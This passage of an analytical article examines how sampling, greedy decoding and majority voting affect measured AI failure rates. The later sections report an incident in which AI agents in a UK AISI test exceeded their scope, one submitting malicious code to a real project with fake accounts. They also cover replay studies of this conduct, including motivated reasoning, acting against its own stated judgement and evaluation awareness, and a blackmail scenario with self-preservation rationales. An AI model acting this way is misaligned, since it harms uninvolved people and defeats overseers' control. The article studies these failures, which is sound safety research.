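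By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. That chance requires a p of about one in 33,000. The 2025 study had found 10.1% of the book at a p of at least one in 1,000, so lowering the threshold about 33-fold added only about two percentage points. A passage with a p of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reach the same 95% chance, so most of the memorised text in this book poses no practical risk from repeated sampling with these prompts. In the 2025 study, however, extending the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with a p of at least one in 1,000 from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

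The comparison with new text also shows that a greedy match isn't always evidence of memorisation. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia passages in its training data. The calibrated rate for similar passages written later was 1.84%. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so chance matches mattered much less.

### Copies with small differences

Greedy decoding misses some memorised passages by only a punctuation mark. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B with the start of a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact ending had a probability of 14.31%, but the greedy ending, which differed by one token, had a probability of 14.77%, so the passage failed the standard test. The total probability of all endings within five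 token changes of the original was at least 71.6%.

The same study measured exact and near-exact copying for 10,000 Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B's training data.

| What counts as a copy | Greedy decoding | p of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token changes | 1.62% | 2.57% |

With exact matching, greedy decoding found 43% as many passages as the probability test. Allowing small differences in wording raised this to 63%, so strict matching caused part of the gap, but a substantial part remained.

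The probability of producing a near-copy is much harder to calculate because so many texts qualify as one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possibilities. Estimating a total probability of 0.1% reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 responses for each passage. The researchers instead used beam search to find the most probable near-copies and added up their probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the total and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

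### Harms with no single target text

Hayes and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same calculation to measure the risk of harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues did so in their forecasts of rare behaviour. However, the probability of one harmful sentence is a lower bound on the probability of the harm.

The bound can be very loose even for near-copies. In Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 passages from *The Great Gatsby* where the exact suffix had zero probability but near-copies had a combined probability of at least 0.1%, and in some cases above 85%. Tiwari and Suh found a name apparently misspelt in the training data as "Mariano Rahoy". The model gave that spelling zero probability but wrote "Mariano Rajoy" with probability 0.97. If the name were private, an exact-match test would have missed a leak that happened almost every time.

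Beam search would help less with most harmful answers. It works for memorised text because the probability is concentrated on a few very similar continuations. A 50-token suffix with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the top-ranked token at most nine times. A model might give dangerous instructions in 10% of its responses even if no single wording has a probability above one in a billion. Adding up the few hundred most probable texts would capture almost none of the risk, and the researcher would again need samples and a judge.

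When many texts count as harmful, greedy decoding can also miss harmful behaviour with a total probability above 50%. In the earlier "Sure" example, greedy decoding didn't return a refusal because the probability of refusing was split among different wordings. The probability of a harmful answer can be split in the same way, so greedy decoding can return a single stock refusal instead.

The calculation is most useful for harms that are a fixed string, such as a password or phone number. In Hayes and colleagues' tests on phone numbers, the gap between greedy decoding and repeated sampling was wider for numbers that appeared more often in the training data. Retries also help an attacker more with these strings, because the attacker can often check whether a phone or card number is real.

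## Majority voting and errors the model repeats

When a harm has no single target text, a developer can sample several responses, count how many have the same outcome, and use the count to choose which one the user sees. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and called it self-consistency. The model works through a problem several times with random sampling, and the program returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

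Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones, because there are many ways to be wrong. They drew 40 responses per question at T = 0.7 from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. On a set of school maths problems, the most common answer was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, so one bad step can lead to a wrong answer even when most samples would have been right.

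Safety verdicts lack this advantage. If the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", unsafe responses can't split their votes among many wrong answers.

### What a vote does to the failure probability

Suppose a developer draws an odd number n of responses, labels each one safe or unsafe, and returns a response from the larger group. If each is unsafe with probability p and the draws are independent, the chance that the user gets an unsafe response is

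Σᵢ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from (n+1)/2 to n.

| p for one response | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 7.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 92.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.97% | practically 100% |

Voting makes failures less common if they occur in a minority of samples and more common if they occur in a majority. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on the choice of each token, but the two methods can move a prompt's failure rate in opposite directions. In the earlier example, "Sure" had a probability of 0.40 and two refusal openings shared the rest. Greedy decoding always complies with that prompt because "Sure" is the most likely token. Voting counts both kinds of refusal together, so a majority vote over 11 samples lowers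 the failure rate from 40% to about 25%, and more samples lower it further.

In the worked set of 100 prompts, five had p = 0.9 and twenty had p = 0.1. Voting over eleven samples would lower the failure rate from 6.5% for a single sample to 5.0%, which greedy decoding achieves with one response. If the five prompts with unsafe greedy responses had p = 0.4 instead, voting would leave a failure rate of 1.2%, compared with 4% for a single sample and 5% for greedy decoding. The extra computation is therefore most worthwhile when many of the prompts that fail under greedy decoding produce unsafe responses less than half the time under sampling.

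A user who can retry gets a new vote each time. If each response has a 10% chance of being unsafe (p = 0.1), 50 single responses would almost certainly include an unsafe one, while 50 majority votes, each over 11 responses, would have only a 1.5% chance of returning one. At p = 0.3, that chance would be 98%.

### When more votes make things worse

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. Either the sample is too small and misses the model's most common answer, or the most common answer is itself wrong. Taking more votes fixes the first problem, but when the most common answer is wrong, it makes a wrong result more likely.

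On a mixed set of prompts, adding votes can lower the average failure rate and then raise it. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.15 and half have p = 0.55. The average failure rate is 35% with one response, about 32% with three or eleven votes, and 42% with 101 votes, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added. The rate falls quickly in the first group but rises slowly in the second because p is close to one half there. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same rise and fall in the accuracy of majority votes.

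The closest test on safety questions is *SafeLawBench* (2025), which compared single answers with majority votes for 20 models on questions about safety and the law. Voting improved the average accuracy of 18 models, all of which scored above 49%. Vicuna 7B, whose answers varied most between runs, gained the most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other stable models barely changed. Vicuna 13B, which had low accuracy and high variability, got slightly worse. This pattern matches the table's predictions, but choosing the right answer to a legal question is different from refusing a harmful request.

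Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 responses at T = 0.7 to each of 198 hard science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These percentages count all losses equally, whether a drop from 2% to zero or the largest drop, which was 47 percentage points. The averages rose because a few large gains, of up to 70 points, outweighed the losses.

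Bahuguna then looked for a way to tell from the samples which votes to trust. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide. On the questions where the responses agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Llama's most common answer was right more often on the questions where its responses agreed least.

The probability of the final answer token didn't help either. Even when one of Qwen's responses disagreed with the most common answer, the letter it chose was typically hundreds of millions of times as likely as any other option at that point. Random sampling had affected the reasoning, and by the end the model gave nearly all the probability to the answer that reasoning had reached. Lowering the temperature for the answer token alone would therefore have changed almost nothing.

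Some systems use majority votes to train the model as well as to choose its answers. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model while it is in use, counting its own majority answers as correct. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this reinforces whichever behaviour dominates, safe or harmful, and makes the model's reasoning worse. Harmful behaviour that wins the vote could then become harder to remove, even after the developer stops using votes.

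### Votes that share a cause

The voting formula assumes independent votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes when N voters are each right with probability p and any two have an average correlation of ρ:

p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

As voters are added, the variance shrinks towards zero if ρ = 0, but never falls below p(1−p)ρ if ρ is positive. N correlated votes give the same variance as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 11 votes are equivalent to fewer than four independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than five.

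*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the majority's error rate with unlimited voters, assuming that a shared, normally distributed factor contributes to every voter's errors. If each voter is wrong 30% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 23% of the time.

Fresh samples from one model on one prompt are independent, apart from anything unusual in the server. Whatever makes the model prone to fail on that prompt is already included in p, its failure rate there. Failures become correlated when a tester pools prompts, and ignoring that correlation is the same mistake as putting an average p into the any-of-k formula. If 30% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a majority vote over 11 samples leaves the failure rate at 30%, while a calculation using the average p would predict 7.8%.

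Votes can also come from a single response. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined methods that repeatedly check a model's provisional answer while it is still reasoning and stop when the answer settles. The checks share most of their reasoning, so an early mistake affects every later check. Their agreement shows only that the model's conclusion hasn't changed within one line of reasoning.

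Different models can make the same errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors probably don't explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, since the vote gave weaker models the same weight as stronger ones.

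### Voting on whether to refuse

Wang and colleagues note that their method needs a fixed set of possible answers, or some way to decide whether two free-text answers agree. For refusals, a judge usually decides this. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a procedure where the judge labels several responses and the system returns one with the majority label, or refuses if there is a tie. This takes three to five times as much computation as a single response, which makes it impractical for busy services, according to the paper.

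The paper also warns that the procedure fails when every response is unsafe. But the judge must also fail for an unsafe response to get through, because the system returns a standard refusal if the judge flags every response. A developer with a reliable judge may not need a vote, because the judge could check one response and block it if it is unsafe. A vote is more useful when the judge makes random errors, or when the developer wants to answer a harmless request that the model refuses only occasionally.

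A stricter rule would refuse if any sampled response is a refusal. On a harmful prompt with p = 0.7, a majority vote of 11 responses fails 92% of the time. The stricter rule would fail only when all 11 responses are unsafe, which happens 2% of the time. But if the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request 10% of the time, this rule would raise that rate to 69%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how many harmless requests such a veto can block. It combined seven safeguards, one of which takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt, and refused a request if any safeguard flagged it. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, the combination should have refused 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. On a second set of harmless prompts, it refused 398 of 400. This was partly because the voting step and another safeguard change what the model receives, and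 together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Five of the seven safeguards did not reduce successful attacks when tested individually.

### Semantic entropy

Researchers have studied the limits of agreement between samples most thoroughly for factual errors, where they can often check the answer against a reference. The aim in this work is usually to warn the user, so a program measures how much the samples disagree instead of choosing the most common answer.

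In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

Their method draws ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if a share qⱼ of the answers falls into group j, the semantic entropy is

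−Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

The entropy over meanings, in natural logarithms, is zero when all ten answers have the same meaning, 0.33 when they split nine to one between two meanings, and 0.69 when they split evenly between two.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Three rival methods had AUROCs between 0.687 and 0.698, including ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. The test counted every kind of error, including consistent ones that semantic entropy isn't designed to catch, so the method should do better on confabulations alone.

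The grouping step can fail. When Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, its output was sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly classified the answers as a confabulation. Longer texts are even harder to group, because two biographies can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into individual claims, wrote questions about them and measured how much the answers to each question disagreed.

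Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Like the flip rate, it measures only how much the answers vary, so a model that gives the same false answer every time scores zero.

Such cases are common in later tests. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined questions on which models had hallucinated, or produced unsupported content. The share whose sampled answers all fell into one group, giving zero semantic entropy, ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Token probabilities partly separated these hallucinations from correct single-group answers. On six of seven datasets, the models were typically less certain of their wording when they hallucinated, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

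### Errors made with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show that a model can consistently make an error even when it has learned the right answer. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction training, and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. To find facts a model had learned, they kept trivia questions that it answered correctly in one greedy response and five responses sampled at T = 0.5.

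They then added context to each question. In one version, the user asks in a childlike tone for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob take a test, and the text contains small deliberate mistakes. If the greedy answer was now wrong, the model had made an error despite knowing the fact.

Between 10% and 40% of these errors exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With the childlike prompt, about a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Temperature zero and majority voting would both be unlikely to correct an answer whose first token has a probability above 0.5. Accordingly, a method based on disagreement among samples missed more of the errors than two methods based on token probabilities and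 entropy, though those also missed many.

The high-certainty errors also recurred across the two contexts. For Mistral on one set of questions, 28% of the questions with a high-certainty error in either context had one in both, compared with 5% for same-sized groups of errors chosen at random. This is strong evidence that the errors are not just noise. The other 72% had one in only one context, so asking a question in several different ways might correct errors that resampling the same prompt would not. Simhi and colleagues do not propose a remedy.

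Larger models may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but errors repeated across samples stayed as common or increased. All four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activations improved detection considerably, because different models often repeat different errors. The Colombian law results suggest that this benefit may be smaller on multiple-choice questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

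### Thirty questions about suicide, asked 100 times each

Repeated errors matter just as much when the question is whether a chatbot should answer at all. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times and recorded whether each response answered directly. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer would be. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the tests took place in October 2024 and used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

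Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, while Gemini did so 25% of the time. On high-risk questions, the direct-answer rates were 78% for ChatGPT, 69% for Claude and 20% for Gemini.

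These averages don't show how consistently the chatbots answered each question, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers gives the rate for each one. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five newer models. They asked each question 100 times through the developer interface (API), at a temperature of 0.7 where possible, and 100 times through the public chatbot. Their results give the following counts.

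| Model | API: never / sometimes / always answered | Public chatbot: never / sometimes / always answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 / 8 / 15 | 3 / 15 / 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 / 6 / 21 | 8 / 3 / 19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 / 3 / 22 | 9 / 11 / 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 / 8 / 16 | 4 / 8 / 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 / 0 / 24 | 6 / 16 / 8 |

Through the API, 125 of the 150 combinations of model and question gave the same verdict all 100 times, despite random sampling. Through the public chatbots, 97 of 150 did. The chatbots add their own instructions and filters, which may explain some of the difference.

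Three questions were about how to make sure a suicide attempt succeeds. The models answered them directly only three times in 3,000 responses, all through Gemini's public chatbot. The models refused the other three very-high-risk questions much less consistently. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them 90%, 99% and 100% of the time, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never answered any of them in the 2024 tests. The public version of Claude refused all three every time. Consistent refusal by one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will refuse, or that the same model will refuse without the company's extra safeguards.

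Voting could make a noticeable difference only where the verdicts were mixed, and it wouldn't always help. On one high-risk question about poisons, GPT-5.3 gave a direct answer 70% of the time through the API and Gemini 20%. A majority vote of 11 would raise GPT-5.3's rate to 92% and lower Gemini's to about 1%.

A direct answer can be safe. Two of the questions ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and Cantor and colleagues consider it appropriate to answer them directly and offer crisis resources. Grok answered both every time through the API, but its public chatbot didn't answer either of them directly in 200 attempts, so a majority vote among those responses wouldn't have produced a direct answer.

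## Agents tested by replaying the same task

The chatbots in the suicide tests gave one response to each question. An AI agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, a tool carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next prompt. A long task can take hundreds of these steps. Setting the temperature to zero does less to make an agent's behaviour predictable, because other things besides the decoder can vary between runs and small failure rates add up over many steps.

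### Small rates over many steps

If each step fails with probability 0.1%, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten steps, 18% over 200 steps (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and 63% over 1,000 steps. A developer who wants at most 1% of 200-step runs to contain a failure needs a failure rate of about 0.005% per step. Confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of single-step tests.

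This is the any-of-k formula with steps in place of attempts, and averages mislead here too. Suppose that one run in 50 fails on 5% of its steps and the other 49 never fail. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only 2% of runs contain a failure. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the formula's prediction and this example, because each step builds on the ones before it. For example, a wrong conclusion at step 20 is still in the prompt at step 21.

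### Why greedy runs diverge

If its tools always returned the same text, an agent using greedy decoding would repeat its run exactly, apart from rounding differences caused by server load. Most tools are less predictable. A command's output may include the time, a web search may return its results in a different order, a slow server may cause a timeout, and a person may or may not answer an email. Each difference changes the agent's next prompt, so the agent may respond differently even with greedy decoding.

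Most of these differences won't affect what the agent does next, but a long run has many of them. If each step had a 2% chance of a difference that changed the next action, 55% of runs would still have taken the same actions after 30 steps, and only about 2% after 200. Once two runs take different actions, they get different results, which usually makes them diverge further.

An agent at temperature zero can fail on some runs of a task and not on others. Testers have to repeat the whole task to estimate how often it fails, as they would with sampling.

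### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), it ran the test 122 times across several models, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten runs.

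Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs with confirmed out-of-scope actions were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. The tenth must have been one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the only other model with such actions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no part in the test, and used fake accounts to push for its approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

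Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. One run out of 43 is 2%, with an interval from below 0.1% to 12%. A tester who ran Mythos 5 once would probably have seen nothing wrong. If the true rate of the most serious conduct is one in 43, there is a 36% chance that it would not appear in another 43 runs.

The out-of-scope actions were also clustered. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs, but if they had been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about 14. This may be partly because the instructions differed between runs. Some mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and in seven of ten runs with this error, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route. Some of the variation between runs therefore came from the task rather than the decoder.

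### Continuing from just before the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run for AISI, starting from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, a process called compaction replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for this moment, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and let a model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the tool results, so the replays could not harm anyone.

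To find out what would make the model stop, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as a statement that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope. They ran 25 replays for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 per model. Across ten models, the agent continued the attack in 42% of replays, including those in which it only prepared a harmful action.

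Mythos 5 attacked about equally often however many clarifications the summary contained. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so its probability of continuing is at least 89% with 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section with a statement that the maintainer was real and an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays, or 12%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers usually put such limits in the system prompt or the user's request, so the result may not apply to a ban stated there.

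The replays partly answer whether the first event was a chance draw. The chance that a full run ends in this attack is

P(reaching that point) × P(attacking from that point)

All 25 replays continued the attack, so the second factor was close to 1. If it had been one half, only about 12 would have continued. Only one of the 43 original runs contained the attack, so the first factor must have been small, around 2%. Chance therefore played a large part in whether a run reached that point, but very little in what happened next. Estimating the first factor more precisely would take many more complete runs, because replays from a late point give no information about it.

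Other evidence also suggests that the conduct was not a fluke. In separate tests that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5's reasoning in these tests was also biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and that other Claude models had similar problems.

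### Errors that carry over from step to step

The researchers also asked the models direct questions at the same point in the task. With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task with the same summary. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

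Safety testers therefore can't use a low failure rate on single questions to put a limit on an agent's failure rate. Mythos 5 could answer a thousand times that the attack was unacceptable and still carry it out when run as an agent.

When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave the same poor reasons. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training data or methods.

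Mythos 5 also became more likely to say, wrongly, that the maintainer was simulated as the run went on. The researchers tracked this by questioning it after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. A model that judged the tool results found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the task in 18 replays, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. These steps are far from independent, so multiplying a per-step rate by the number of steps would describe this agent's behaviour poorly.

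### How eight models compared

Replaying one incident can't show how common such conduct is, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge. They ran each scenario two to five times per model and counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope of the task.

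| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
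| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical barriers |

Mythos 5 typically took 196 turns when a run used its full budget of 200. If the turns were independent, a failure rate of 0.47% per turn would cause 60% of runs to fail. A tester who drew 200 single responses at that per-turn rate would have a 39% chance of seeing no failures.

The 60% figure also doesn't show whether the same scenarios failed every time. The roughly 300 failures could have come from 60 scenarios that failed on all five runs, or from 100 scenarios that each failed on three. Mythos 5 could therefore have behaved safely on every run in anywhere from zero to 40 scenarios.

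Some zeros in the table are less reassuring than others. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its rate could be higher where an attack is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reached its context limit before the end of the test in 153 of its 200 runs.

Some models, including Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, almost never attempted delivery in these scenarios but often continued the attack in the replays. The replays used a looser definition of an attack, which explains some of the difference. But they also started with a plan and a fake account already in place, a point these models would seldom have reached by themselves. A low failure rate over full runs may therefore depend on a model avoiding the early steps, and it is weak evidence of how the model would behave if it took over a task that had already gone wrong under another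 agent.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in either test, across 225 replays and 300 scenario runs. By the 3/n rule, its average failure rate is probably below about 1% in each, but only for tasks that it treats as it treated these. The later Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test. Running the same scenarios more often would narrow the error bars but wouldn't settle this disagreement.

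GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure may have the opposite problem of overstating how often it would attack real targets, because its output correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. However, Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad conduct for this reason, because Mythos 5's output had also described real targets as simulated.

### Finding where a run was decided

The AISI replays restarted the run from one point. Restarting it from many points can show where the outcome was decided. Suppose that 2% of continuations from step 10 end in an attack, 3% from step 50, 60% from step 90 and 98% from step 130. The largest increase is between steps 50 and 90, and the tester can narrow the range by resampling from points within it. With 25 continuations per point, the standard error of each estimate is at most ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect an increase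 of this size.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly regenerated the reasoning that models write before they act. They used a fictional scenario in which a model may blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that had led to blackmail. They then cut each text off before every sentence and generated 100 new continuations from each cut.

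The researchers measured how much a sentence matters by comparing outcomes when the model wrote that sentence with outcomes when it wrote something different. A model often makes the same point again a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and counted the attempts.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, took about one to four attempts to remove. Removing them hardly changed how often the model turned to blackmail. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and they started out equally likely, a change of that size would move the blackmail rate from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly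 rationalisations and that the decision to blackmail came from noticing leverage and planning to use it.

The researchers also tried to steer the models by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other texts had little effect. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced such a sentence by itself, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. The clarifications in the AISI replays were also text that the model had not written, so Mythos 5 might have responded more to the same facts if it had discovered them while working. But inserted text can still work, since the explicit ban was inserted too and cut the attacks from 25 in 25 to three in 25.

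Some outcomes have no single deciding point. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They took reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it, copied longer and longer parts of it into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. Over 40 questions, the share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually, because each sentence made the hinted answer slightly more likely and the effects accumulated. The growing error in Mythos 5's answers during its attack looks similar, although nobody has resampled that run sentence by sentence.

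The method is harder to apply to tool use than to reasoning, because the tester has to restore everything the agent has changed, including files, accounts and messages. A tester can restore a sandbox from a saved copy, but a real person would remember emails from earlier runs, so a simulator has to play that person's part.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to score a run that branches into several endings: use the last branch, count a failure if any branch failed, or take the average. If one of four branches is unsafe, the run scores 1 under the second rule and 0.25 under the third, while its score under the first depends on whether the unsafe branch came last. The average estimates the probability of failure from the branching point, whereas the second rule measures how often at least one of four branches fails.

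### What temperature zero would have changed

None of these experiments compared sampling with greedy decoding. Macar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. Järviniemi and colleagues list the reasoning effort for each model but no temperature, so they probably used the defaults. They may have been unable to set the temperature for several of their models, because the developers no longer let users do so. The only direct evidence here on agents is the earlier comparison with BOA, in which greedy decoding missed some unsafe runs.

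The replays still allow a guess about temperature zero. From the point just before the attack, at least 89% of Mythos 5's sampled continuations would probably carry it out. A greedy run could be an exception, but with so few safe continuations, it would most likely still have attacked. With the explicit ban, only about 12% of continuations attacked, and greedy decoding might well have prevented those attacks.

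The effect on full runs is much harder to predict. Only about one run in 43 reached the point of attack. Greedy runs might not reach it, or they might reach it regularly, because a path made up of top-ranked choices can still be rare under sampling. To find out, a tester would need to control the model's temperature and do the same number of complete runs at each setting, since even the greedy runs would not all be the same.

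## Which safety metric fits which deployment

A company that deploys an agent often can't choose between greedy decoding and sampling, but it may have other controls, such as limits on retries or on model calls per task. The most useful safety metric depends on these controls and on how the harm from failures adds up.

In some deployments, harm grows with the number of failures. If a shopping assistant insults two customers, the second insult does about as much damage as the first. A good metric here is the expected number of failures, which is the single-sample failure rate times the number of requests. In other deployments, the first failure does nearly all the damage. Someone who gets a working password from the model doesn't need to get it again, so the relevant metric is the chance of at least one failure in all the attempts that person can make.

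### Two models that change places

Suppose a tester compares two models on 100 prompts. Model A always gives an unsafe response to five prompts and never to the other 95. Model B has a failure probability of 0.05 on 40 prompts and zero on the other 60, and all its greedy responses are safe. The table also includes the earlier worked example, in which five prompts had p = 0.9 and twenty had p = 0.1.

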